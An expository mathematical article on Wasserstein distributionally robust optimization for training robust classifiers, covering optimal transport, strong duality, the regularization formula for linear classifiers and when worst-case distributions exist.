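# Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization for robust classifiers: the minimax problem over continuous distributions

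## The minimax problem and the terms it needs

A classifier is a function with parameters $\theta$ that assigns a label to an input, such as "benign" or "malignant" to a scan. Training means choosing $\theta$ to make the average loss small, where the loss $\ell(\theta, v)$ measures how badly the classifier does on a labelled example $v = (x, y)$ with input $x$ and correct label $y$. Training normally uses a smooth surrogate loss instead of counting mistakes, because the count changes in jumps as $\theta$ varies and gives gradient methods no slope to follow. The surrogate is often cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

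Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/n$ on each of the $n$ training examples. The classifier is then used on examples from a different distribution. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) allows for this by choosing the $\theta$ that minimizes the worst average loss over a set of distributions around a reference distribution $P$. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. They describe DRO as a blend of stochastic programming, which assumes one known distribution, and robust optimization, which uses no probabilities and prepares for the worst single outcome. In Wasserstein DRO, a distribution counts as close to $P$ if one can rearrange $P$ into it without moving much probability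 mass very far.

*New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) mentions three reasons why training data and later data can differ. A finite sample never matches the population it came from, so there is always some estimation error. The population may also change between training and use, which is called distribution shift. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner that makes every image a little darker. Finally, the later data may include adversarial examples, which are inputs with seemingly negligible noise that makes a neural network give the wrong answer.

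Under distribution shift, the population of inputs changes, usually unintentionally, and some inputs may end up far from anything in the training set. In an adversarial perturbation, an attacker slightly alters an ordinary input, choosing the direction with the classifier in mind. An attacker who alters every input also produces a new distribution, so one framework can cover both cases. But the budgets differ, because the attacker has a cap on each change, while a shift may leave most inputs alone and move a few a long way.

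### Couplings, distances and maps

Gaspard Monge asked in 1781 how to move a pile of earth into a new shape at the least cost. The modern version of the question has two probability distributions, $P$ and $Q$, in place of the piles. A coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $\pi$ of a start point $x$ and an end point $x'$, such that $x$ on its own has distribution $P$ and $x'$ on its own has distribution $Q$. It amounts to a complete set of moving instructions: for every start point it fixes what share of the mass there goes to which destination. If moving a unit of mass over a distance $d$ costs $d^p$, the Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the least average cost over all couplings, with the $p$-th root taken at the end:

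$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\,\|x-x'\|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose $P$ has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and $Q$ has half at 1 and half at 2. One plan moves both halves right by 1. Another leaves the mass at 1 in place and moves the mass at 0 to 2. With $p=1$, both plans have the same transport cost, since $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot1=1$ and $\tfrac12\cdot2=1$. With $p=2$, the first plan's transport cost is still 1, but the second's is $\tfrac12\cdot 4=2$. Increasing the order $p$ raises the transport cost of a long move relative to that of several short ones.

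In the limit of large $p$, only the longest move matters, which gives the distance of order infinity, $W_\infty$. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the amount of mass making that move is then irrelevant, as long as it is more than zero. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives an informal definition in which $Q$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $P$ if one can produce $Q$ by moving each point by at most $\epsilon$. Distances of different orders can differ even in a small example, which starts with all the mass at 0 and compares two changes.

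| Change | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $W_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the mass moves to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One hundredth of the mass moves to 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$ around $P$ is the set of all distributions within distance $\delta$ of $P$. With $\delta=1$, the ball of order 2 contains both changes in the table, but the ball of order infinity contains only the first. So $W_\infty$ fits an attacker with a cap on how far each input can move, while $W_2$ allows a few inputs to move far if most move little. The distance never decreases as the order rises, so the $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\delta$ lies within the $W_2$ ball of the same radius. A bound on the worst expected loss over the $W_2$ ball therefore also holds for every attack that moves each input by at most $\delta$, though it may be loose because the $W_2$ ball also contains distributions that such an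 attacker could not produce.

A transport map is a simpler way to describe how mass moves. It is a function $T$ that sends each point $x$ to one point $T(x)$. The pushforward of $P$ by $T$, written $T_\#P$, is the distribution of $T(x)$ when $x$ has distribution $P$. Formally, $T_\#P$ gives each region $A$ the mass that $P$ gives to the points that $T$ sends into $A$. Once $T$ is known, we can sample from $T_\#P$ by sampling $x$ from $P$ and applying $T$.

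Every transport map defines a coupling, but some couplings do not come from a map. If $P$ has all its mass at 0 and $Q$ has half its mass at $-1$ and half at $+1$, no map turns $P$ into $Q$, because a function can send 0 to only one place. A coupling can split the mass between the two points, and the distance $W_2$ is 1. If $P$ is instead spread evenly over the interval from $-1$ to 1, the map that sends negative numbers to $-1$ and positive numbers to $+1$ produces the same $Q$ without splitting any mass. Its average squared distance is $1/3$, the least possible.

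Brenier's theorem (1991) generalizes this example. If $P$ has a density and both $P$ and $Q$ have finite second moments (a finite average of $\|x\|^2$), then the optimal coupling for squared distance is a transport map. This map is the gradient of a convex function and is unique up to a set of points of probability zero. In the example, the convex function is $|x|$, whose slope is $-1$ on the left and $+1$ on the right. On a line, the gradient condition means that the map never reverses the order of two points. $Q$ does not need a density and may consist of two atoms, as it does here.

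An empirical distribution consists of atoms, so it has no density. Work that relies on the theorem therefore takes $P$ to be a smooth distribution underlying the data and uses the training examples to estimate averages under it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) do this in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, and they state that their theory leaves out the error from having finitely many samples.

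### The ball, the penalty and the labels

With these terms the robust training problem takes one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q:\ W_2(Q,P)\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v).$$

For each $\theta$, the inner maximum is the classifier's highest expected loss over all distributions in the ball. The outer minimization finds the classifier for which this worst-case loss is lowest. When $\delta=0$, the ball contains only $P$ and the problem becomes ordinary training.

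A second version drops the ball and puts a price on transport instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v)-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\,W_2(P,Q)^2.$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all distributions with a finite second moment. The smaller $\gamma$ is, the more heavily the problem penalises transport and the closer $Q$ stays to $P$. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, work with the penalised problem because they regard the version with a ball of arbitrary radius as intractable for deep networks. They therefore give up prescribing the radius in advance.

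When a penalty with fixed $\gamma$ replaces the fixed radius, the size of the perturbation depends on the classifier. Suppose the inputs lie on a line and the classifier's loss has constant slope $a$. Moving a point by $t$ raises the loss by $at$ and incurs a penalty of $t^2/(2\gamma)$, and the difference is largest at $t=\gamma a$. Every point therefore moves by $\gamma a$, and the worst-case distribution is at distance $\gamma|a|$ from $P$. With $\gamma=0.1$, this effective radius is 0.1 for a classifier of slope 1 and 0.5 for one of slope 5. The radius also changes as training changes $\theta$, so two classifiers trained with the same $\gamma$ may have faced perturbations of different sizes.

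Labels need separate treatment. An example is a pair of input and label, and the definitions so far would let mass move from a picture labelled "3" to the same picture labelled "8", which is a cheap way to raise the loss and usually not the threat that anyone has in mind. Sinha and colleagues rule it out through the transport cost. In the case of squared distance the cost becomes

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\},$$

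where the last factor is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. Changing a label now costs infinitely much, so no distribution in the ball involves such a change. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) has a general price $\kappa$ for perturbing the label and treats $\kappa=\infty$ as the special case in which only inputs move; a finite $\kappa$ would allow for some mislabelled data. The same device can protect parts of an input. If the cost is infinite for any change outside a small region of an image, the adversary can alter only that patch.

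Because the cost of changing a label is infinite, mass never moves between labels, and every $Q$ in the ball has the same class proportions as $P$. A classifier that is robust over the ball therefore has no guarantee against a change in those proportions, such as a disease becoming three times as common. Each input also keeps its label however far it moves. With a large enough radius, a picture of a 3 can become one that any person would read as an 8, and "3" is still the correct answer in the robust problem. Brenier's theorem can still be applied within each class, to the distribution of inputs with that label.

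### Why the inner variable is so large

The outer variable $\theta$ is a list of numbers, which a computer can store and improve step by step even if it is very long. The inner variable $Q$ is a distribution on $\mathbb{R}^d$, which assigns a probability to every region of the space. One could approximate $Q$ by cutting the space into cells and recording one probability per cell. For the MNIST images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, distinguishing just two shades per pixel already gives $2^{784}$ cells, or about $10^{236}$. No finite list of numbers describes every distribution exactly, and in this sense the problem is infinite-dimensional. Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem" and regard it as the key feature that sets DRO apart from deterministic, stochastic and robust optimization.

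A transport map $T$ is still an infinite-dimensional variable, since it has a value at each of infinitely many points. A neural network with a fixed number of weights is a finite description, but it can represent only some of the possible maps. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use Brenier's theorem to turn the search for $Q$ into a search for $T$, because a map can be approximated and then applied to new inputs. However, this change of variable makes the inner problem less regular. The expected loss is linear in $Q$ and the ball is convex, so every local maximum over distributions is also a global one, although the space of distributions is too big to handle. As a function of $T$, the expected loss is as irregular as the loss itself, and for a neural network it can have many local maxima.

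Besides being large, the ball is hard to compute with. Shafiee and colleagues recall that checking whether a given $Q$ belongs to it is #P-hard, even for a discrete $P$, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of difficult combinatorial problems. Strong duality still often allows the worst-case value to be computed efficiently, but knowing that value does not by itself provide a distribution that attains it and from which one can sample.

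Other ways of measuring closeness between distributions avoid the infinite search, at least around a data set. The main alternative is the family of $f$-divergences, which compare the two densities $q$ and $p$ point by point:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[f\Big(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big)\Big],$$

with $f$ convex and $f(1)=0$. The choice $f(s)=s\log s$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $Q$ puts mass where $P$ has none, the ratio has a zero in the denominator, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. Around an empirical distribution, a ball of this kind therefore contains only distributions on the training points themselves. The adversary can raise the weight of the hard examples and lower the weight of the easy ones, and can do nothing else. That leaves $n$ weights to choose, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the inner problem then becomes a finite convex program.

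If one training point moves slightly, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new datasets is tiny, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. Now let $P$ have half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and let $Q$ have weights 0.6 and 0.4 on the same two points. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.02 and $W_1$ is 0.1. If the second point is at 100 instead of 1, $W_1$ rises to 10 but the divergence is still 0.02, because it does not depend on where the points are. Reweighting the data makes sense if one expects the same kinds of input in different proportions, but it gives no protection against a darker scan, because no darker scan is in the data. Sinha and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein ball because it includes distributions on points outside the training set and so allows, in a sense, for robustness to unseen data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector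 Machine* (2024) lists a related advantage, that the ball contains both continuous and discrete distributions whatever the form of its centre.

The total variation distance is an exception to the rule that $f$-divergences only reweight. It is half the average of $|q(x)/p(x)-1|$ when $Q$ stays on the support of $P$, and it remains finite when $Q$ leaves that support. It is also the optimal transport cost when every move costs 1, however short. The DRO literature mostly works with restricted balls, which by definition exclude any $Q$ that leaves the support of $P$.

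### Worst-case and least favourable distributions

For a fixed classifier $\theta$, a worst-case distribution is any $Q$ that attains the inner maximum. Turning the order of the two operations around gives a different problem:

$$\max_{Q:\ W_2(Q,P)\le\delta}\ \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v).$$

In the max-min problem, $Q$ is chosen first and the classifier can adapt to it. A solution is a least favourable distribution, on which even the best classifier does badly. The max-min value is never above the min-max value, because whichever is chosen second can be adapted to the first.

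A simple guessing game shows the difference between a worst-case distribution and a least favourable one. Let $P$ have all its mass at 0, let the ball around it have radius 1 in the Wasserstein distance of order 2, and let the loss of a guess $\theta$ be $(\theta-v)^2$ when the outcome is $v$. The ball consists of all $Q$ for which the average of $v^2$ is at most 1. The most robust guess is $\theta=0$, with a worst expected loss of 1. The distribution with all its mass at $+1$ attains that loss, so it is a worst-case distribution for the guess 0, but it is not least favourable because the guess 1 has no loss under it. The distribution with half its mass at $-1$ and half at $+1$ is also worst-case for the guess 0, and it is least favourable because a guess $\theta$ has expected loss $1+\theta^2$ under it, so no guess does better than 0.

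The guess $\theta^*=0$ and the two-point distribution $Q^*$ form a saddle point. That is, for every $Q$ in the ball and every $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\ell(\theta^*,v)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{Q^*}\,\ell(\theta^*,v)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{Q^*}\,\ell(\theta,v).$$

A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium of the game between the classifier and the adversary, since neither side gains by changing its choice alone. If a saddle point exists, min-max and max-min have the same value, and the robust classifier is also optimal for a single distribution, $Q^*$. Shafiee and colleagues warn that equal values do not guarantee a saddle point, because there may be no $\theta$ or no $Q$ that attains them.

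The game also shows when transport maps are not enough for the adversary. The two-point distribution splits the single atom of $P$, which no transport map can do. An adversary limited to maps could only shift the atom, and the guesser could then guess its new position, so the max-min value would fall from 1 to 0 while the min-max value stayed at 1. This cannot happen if $P$ has a density, because by Brenier's theorem each $Q$ in the ball then has a map that carries $P$ to it.

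Whether the two orders agree depends on the classifier's side of the problem. If the guesser can choose only $-1$ or $+1$, each guess has a worst expected loss of 4, with all the mass at the opposite point, so the min-max value is 4. In the other order, the adversary's best choice is still the two-point distribution, with an expected loss of 2. The values differ because the set of guesses is no longer convex. Shafiee and colleagues prove that the two values agree if the parameter set is convex, the loss is convex in $\theta$, and some continuity and growth conditions hold. Linear classifiers with the usual surrogate losses have this convexity. Neural networks do not, so Cheng and colleagues treat min-max and max-min as separate problems. Convexity in $\theta$ is not necessary, however. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) prove that an equilibrium exists in a game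 between an adversary and a classification algorithm, with the perturbation measured by $W_\infty$.

The difference between the two distributions matters for testing, because a worst-case distribution is tailored to one model and its samples may be harmless to another, just as the mass at $+1$ is harmless to a guesser who says 1. A least favourable distribution is hard for every model in the class, so its samples should transfer between models. It is also harder to find, because the quantity to maximise is no longer linear in $Q$. The literature does not use the two terms consistently. Xu and colleagues introduce the least favourable distribution through the saddle point but then use the term for the worst case of one given classifier, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces* (Zhu, Zhu and Xie, 2026) treats the terms as synonyms.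 A method described as sampling from a least favourable distribution may therefore sample from the worst case for a single network, in which case its samples may not be hard for other networks.

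## Linear classifiers, where duality gives an exact answer

Strong duality turns the inner maximum over distributions into a minimum over a single non-negative number. For a linear classifier with one of the usual surrogate losses, we can calculate this minimum by hand, and it equals the ordinary training loss plus a multiple of the size of the weights.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, proved a version of the duality for balls around a set of training samples. Earlier methods used global optimization, which took a lot of computation and could miss the true maximum. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, and Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, then extended the duality result to general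 reference distributions, independently and within days of each other.

### From a distribution to a multiplier

For a fixed classifier, $\ell(x)$ denotes the loss at input $x$, with $\theta$ and the label omitted because both are fixed. The adversary maximizes the expected loss over the Wasserstein ball of order $p$ and radius $\delta$.

The first step replaces distributions by couplings. A distribution $Q$ lies in the ball exactly when some coupling $\pi$ carries $P$ to $Q$ at an average cost of at most $\delta^p$. The adversary can therefore choose $\pi$ directly:

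$$\sup_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\ell(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\sim P,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\|x-x'\|^p\le\delta^p.$$

Here "sup" means the least upper bound, which is the maximum if some $\pi$ attains it. The expected loss and the average cost are both linear in $\pi$, so this is a linear program with infinitely many variables.

Next, put a price $\lambda\ge0$ on each unit of transport cost. Since $\pi$ stays within the budget, adding $\lambda$ times the unspent part of the budget cannot lower the objective:

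$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\ell(x')\ \le\ \lambda\delta^p+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ell(x')-\lambda\|x-x'\|^p\big].$$

The quantity in brackets depends on where the mass at $x$ goes. Whatever destination $\pi$ chooses, the bracket is at most its largest value over all destinations, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\ell(x')\ \le\ \lambda\delta^p+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\ \sup_{x'}\big[\ell(x')-\lambda\|x-x'\|^p\big].$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on the coupling $\pi$, only on the known distribution $P$ and the number $\lambda$. The inequality holds for every allowed $\pi$ and every $\lambda\ge0$, so minimizing the right-hand side over $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, a result called weak duality.

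Strong duality is the claim that the bound is exact:

$$\sup_{Q:\ W_p(Q,P)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\ \sup_{x'}\big[\ell(x')-\lambda\|x-x'\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

Gao and Kleywegt prove it by constructing distributions that attain the bound or come arbitrarily close to it. The expression in braces is convex in $\lambda$ and tends to infinity with $\lambda$, so it has a minimizer $\lambda^*$. Increasing $\lambda$ raises the first term at the rate $\delta^p$ and lowers the second at a rate equal to the average cost of the best moves, and these rates balance at $\lambda^*$. If some points have several equally good destinations, $\delta^p$ lies between the average cost of always choosing the nearest one and that of always choosing the farthest. A suitable mixture of these two plans has average cost exactly $\delta^p$. Under this mixture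 both inequalities above become equalities, so the expected loss equals the bound. Where best destinations do not exist, the proof uses nearly best ones and gets arbitrarily close to the bound.

For the earlier loss with constant slope $a$ on a line, now with a ball of order 2, moving a point a distance $t$ uphill raises its loss by $|a|t$ and incurs a penalty of $\lambda t^2$, so the best net gain is $a^2/(4\lambda)$. Minimizing $\lambda\delta^2+a^2/(4\lambda)$ over $\lambda$ gives $\lambda^*=|a|/(2\delta)$ and a total gain of $|a|\delta$. Moving every point a distance $\delta$ uphill achieves this gain.

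For order 2 and $\lambda=1/(2\gamma)$, the average of pointwise maxima is also the value of the inner penalised problem. The ball problem therefore consists of a family of penalised problems, one for each $\lambda$, and a minimization over $\lambda$. In the example, the minimum occurs at $\gamma=\delta/|a|$, where the penalised adversary moves every point by exactly $\delta$.

Blanchet and Murthy use the same equalities to describe a worst-case coupling when one exists. It moves mass from $x$ only to points that maximize the bracket for that $x$. If $\lambda^*>0$, it uses the whole budget. If $\lambda^*=0$, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to the points of highest loss, and any budget left over cannot increase the expected loss.

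The conditions for the theorem are mild. Blanchet and Murthy assume that the loss has a finite average under $P$ and is upper semicontinuous, which means that it may jump but must take the upper value at the jump. They allow very general cost functions, and the inputs may even be random paths. Gao and Kleywegt take the cost to be a power of a distance and require that the loss grow no faster than that cost far from the data. If it grows faster, the worst case is infinite at every positive radius. For example, with a squared loss and order 1, moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the mass a distance $\delta/\varepsilon$ adds about $\delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the expected loss, which grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

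Neither pair needs the loss to be convex in the input. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume more structure, which lets them reduce the worst case to a finite convex program that standard software can solve. They use samples as the reference distribution and a Wasserstein distance of order 1, and they require the loss to be the largest of finitely many concave functions.

### The worst-case loss of a linear classifier

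The labels are $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of the score $\langle\theta,x\rangle$. The margin $m=y\langle\theta,x\rangle$ is positive when the prediction is right, and large when the prediction is also confident. The logistic loss is $L(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is cross-entropy for two classes. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is $L(m)=\max(0,1-m)$.

The adversary wants to lower the margin. The most that a move of length 1 can lower it is the dual norm of the weights,

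$$\|\theta\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le1}\langle\theta,u\rangle.$$

If the transport cost uses Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the ordinary length of $\theta$. If it uses the largest change to any single pixel, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, because the adversary can then change every pixel at once. In both cases the best direction is the same for all inputs with the same label, and only the length $t$ of the move remains to be chosen. With order 1 and fixed labels, the pointwise maximum is therefore

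$$\sup_{t\ge0}\ \big[L(m-t\|\theta\|_*)-\lambda t\big].$$

Both losses rise at a rate of at most 1 as the margin falls. The hinge loss has this slope everywhere below margin 1, and the logistic loss approaches it as the margin goes to minus infinity. If $\lambda\ge\|\theta\|_*$, no move gains more than it costs, so the best choice is $t=0$ and the maximum is $L(m)$. If $\lambda<\|\theta\|_*$, a long enough move gains more than it costs, and the net gain grows without limit. The dual objective is therefore infinite for $\lambda$ below $\|\theta\|_*$. From there on it is $\lambda\delta$ plus the average training loss, so the minimum is at $\lambda^*=\|\theta\|_*$:

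$$\sup_{Q:\ W_1(Q,P)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q\,L\big(y\langle\theta,x\rangle\big)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL\big(y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle\big)+\delta\,\|\theta\|_*.$$

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, proved this for the logistic loss. A convex loss minus a distance is neither convex nor concave in the input, so in general a search for its maximum can get stuck at a local maximum. They therefore write the logistic loss as the upper envelope of infinitely many linear functions. For each linear function the maximization is easy, since either leaving the input unchanged is best or the gain is unlimited. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, extended the formula to the hinge loss and to every other convex $L$ with bounded slope. If the steepest slope of $L$ is not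 1, the penalty is multiplied by that slope.

Robust training now means choosing $\theta$ to minimize the right-hand side, which is convex in $\theta$. For 1,000 training samples, the solver in the 2015 paper took 4.2 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for ordinary logistic regression.

Statisticians had long used such norm penalties, called regularization, to keep a model from fitting noise in a small sample. Duality gives a meaning to the penalty's weight, which equals the radius of the ball. The formula does not produce the common squared penalty $c\,\|\theta\|_2^2$, but Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues recall that for every radius, some weight $c$ makes the squared penalty give the same classifier, and vice versa.

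If flipping a label has a finite transport cost $\kappa$, the worst-case logistic loss gains a third term, the average of $\max(0,\ m_i-\kappa\lambda)$ over the training points. Flipping the label of a point with margin $m$ raises its logistic loss by exactly $m$, so only the points that the classifier gets right with most confidence contribute to this term. A lower $\kappa$ includes more of them.

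In 2015 Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared three versions of logistic regression on six data sets: the ordinary version, one with a norm penalty, and one with a finite transport cost for changing a label. Their average test accuracies in separating handwritten 5s from 6s were 94.9%, 95.7% and 96.7%, respectively. Across the six data sets, the norm penalty alone added between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points. It had a larger effect on the average loss on the worst test examples, reducing it from 14.1 to 1.35 on the same digits. The version with the finite label cost reduced it further, to 0.84. Because these gains are on ordinary test data, they are evidence of protection against estimation error, not against an attacker.

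### Mass that runs off to infinity

The formula gives the worst-case loss but doesn't show whether any distribution attains it. Suppose there is a single data point with margin 2, a classifier with $\|\theta\|_*=5$, and a radius of $\delta=0.1$. The logistic loss at margin 2 is 0.127, and the penalty is $0.1\cdot5=0.5$, so the worst-case loss is 0.627. Moving all the mass by 0.1 toward the decision boundary lowers the margin to 1.5 and raises the loss to only 0.201. The adversary can raise the expected loss further by moving less of the mass a greater distance, while keeping the average distance at 0.1.

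| Share of the mass moved | Distance | Margin after the move | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| One tenth | 1 | −3 | 0.419 |
| One hundredth | 10 | −48 | 0.606 |
| One thousandth | 100 | −498 | 0.625 |

When the share $\varepsilon$ is small, the expected loss is about $2.13\,\varepsilon$ below the bound, so the adversary can always do a little better with a smaller share. No distribution reaches the bound of 0.627, because the slope of the logistic loss is strictly below 1 and a move of length $t > 0$ therefore raises the loss by less than $5t$. Any plan that moves mass an average distance of at most 0.1 thus gains less than 0.5.

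The distributions do not converge to a worst case either. The moved share goes to zero as its distance goes to infinity, which leaves only the original data point, with a loss of 0.127. In 2017 Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues constructed such a sequence for linear classifiers in general by moving an ever smaller part of one training sample ever farther away. These distributions are not very useful as a picture of plausible future data, since they can place a thousandth of the inputs a hundred units away and leave all the others unchanged.

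With the hinge loss, whether a worst-case distribution exists can depend on the data. A point with margin 2 has no loss until its margin falls below 1. Moving a share $\varepsilon$ of its mass as far as the budget allows gives an expected loss of $0.5-\varepsilon$, so again no distribution attains the bound of 0.5. A point with margin 0.5 is already on the sloping part of the loss. Moving all of its mass by 0.1 reduces the margin to 0 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 1, which is exactly the bound. Gao and Kleywegt give a simpler example, with all the mass at 0 and the loss $\max(0,x-a)$ on the positive half-line, where a worst-case distribution exists for $a\le0$ but not for $a>0$.

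Their general criterion for inputs in $\mathbb{R}^d$ compares $\lambda^*$ with the growth rate of the loss, the limiting ratio of loss to transport cost far from the data. If $\lambda^*$ is larger, the loss gained by moving mass very far is less than $\lambda^*$ times the transport cost, and a worst-case distribution exists. If the two are equal, existence is not guaranteed. It depends on whether there are optimal points to move mass to and whether moving mass to them can use up the transport budget. For a linear classifier with order 1, both equal $\|\theta\|_*$, so the equality case always applies.

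With a ball of order 2, a worst case exists in the logistic loss example, because the squared transport cost eventually outgrows a loss that rises only linearly. At radius 0.1, the worst case moves all the mass by 0.1 and gives a loss of 0.201. An attacker who can move every input by at most 0.1 can cause the same loss. The norm formula is a valid upper bound for both, since the order-1 ball contains the other two, but in this example it is three times too high. Training with the norm penalty therefore protects against rare, very large changes that an attacker with this limit could not make.

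A worst-case distribution also exists when the inputs are bounded. Suppose no input can move farther than 1, for instance because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. The second row of the table is then the best the adversary can do, and 0.419 is the exact worst-case loss. For bounded inputs, the norm formula in general gives only an upper bound. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a finite convex program that accounts for these input bounds if the loss consists of finitely many linear pieces, as the hinge loss does.

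### Splitting one data point

The worst-case distribution in the bounded example has two atoms, with a tenth of the mass at distance 1 and nine tenths at the original point. No transport map can produce it from a single data point, so the adversary needs a coupling. The best map, shown in the first row of the table, gives a loss of 0.201, compared with 0.419 for the worst case.

Gao and Kleywegt prove that if a worst-case distribution exists around $N$ samples, there is one that splits at most one sample and so has at most $N+1$ atoms. The proof of strong duality gives each sample at most two destinations, a near one and a far one, and so at most $2N$ atoms in total. The adversary then chooses, for each sample, the share between 0 and 1 that goes to the far destination. The expected loss and the single budget constraint are both linear in these $N$ shares, so this linear program has an optimal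 solution in which at most one share lies strictly between 0 and 1. Every other sample moves or stays in place as a whole.

In the example where no point can move farther than 1, suppose there are two data points, each with margin 2 and half the mass, and the radius is 0.6. Moving all of the first point's mass a distance of 1 uses 0.5 of the radius, and the remaining 0.1 is enough to move a fifth of the second point's mass the same distance. The resulting distribution has three atoms and an expected loss of about 1.88. Moving three fifths of each point's mass a distance of 1 gives the same loss with four atoms, so a worst-case distribution need not have the simple form, although the first one does.

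Splitting helps the adversary here because the loss is convex along the adversary's direction, so distributing the movement unevenly raises the expected loss more than distributing it evenly. If the loss is instead concave in the input, the adversary can replace the two halves of a split point with a single point at their average position without lowering the expected loss or raising the transport cost. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the adversary then needs only maps. The worst-case coupling is also a map when almost every $x$ has a unique best destination, as Blanchet and Murthy show.

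A particle method moves each training sample as a whole, so it can miss worst cases that split a sample. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the worst-case loss it finds is never higher than the worst-case loss over the Wasserstein ball. The two are equal if, for every $\theta$, some training sample lies where the loss has its steepest slope. For the hinge loss, this holds when no linear classifier separates the training data with a margin of at least 1. It never holds for the logistic loss, which only approaches its steepest slope as the margin goes to negative infinity.

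The gap matters less as the sample grows. With 1,000 data points at margin 2, moving one whole point by 100 gives the expected loss in the last row of the table, which is within about 0.002 of the bound. With only a few points, we can replace each with $K$ copies and move every copy separately. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the result converges to the exact worst case as $K$ grows, provided the change in the loss is at most a constant plus a multiple of the distance.

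### Losses that are not convex, and networks

Suppose the hinge loss is capped at 1, so that $L(m)=\min(1,\max(0,1-m))$. This loss is continuous but not convex, and strong duality still holds. For the data point with margin 2, the shortest move that reaches the maximum loss of 1 has length 0.4. A budget of 0.1 is enough to move a quarter of the mass that far, which gives an expected loss of 0.25. The dual gives the same value, since $0.1\lambda+\max(0,1-0.4\lambda)$ has its minimum of 0.25 at $\lambda=2.5$. The norm formula would instead give 0.5.

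When the loss is not convex, the evaluation of the pointwise maximum fails. A convex loss that is steep somewhere stays at least as steep farther along the same line, so a dual variable below its steepest slope always leads to an infinite gain. A nonconvex loss can be steep over a short stretch and then level off. The optimal dual variable is then lower than the steepest slope, and finding it means solving the pointwise maximization for each data point. For the capped hinge loss, this is still a search over a single number, the length of the move, because the classifier is linear.

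This last simplification fails for a deep network, because the best direction differs from one input to the next and can change as the input moves. Strong duality still holds if the network's loss is continuous with bounded slope, but finding each pointwise maximum means searching all inputs for the highest point of an irregular function, which is hard in general.

One can still get an upper bound without solving the pointwise maximum. Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the greatest rate at which it can change with the input. Setting $\lambda=K$ in the dual shows that the worst-case loss over the order-1 ball is at most the average training loss plus $\delta K$. Computing $K$ exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues replace it with the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices and similar factors for the activation functions,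 which gives an easily computed penalty.

This product can be far too large. For example, a network with one input, two hidden units that both compute $\max(0,x)$, and an output equal to the first unit minus the second always outputs 0, so no change to the input can affect the loss. Yet each layer has norm $\sqrt2$, so with a logistic loss the bound adds $2\delta$. Training with such a penalty gives a known upper bound on the worst-case loss, but that bound may be far above the particular network's actual worst case.

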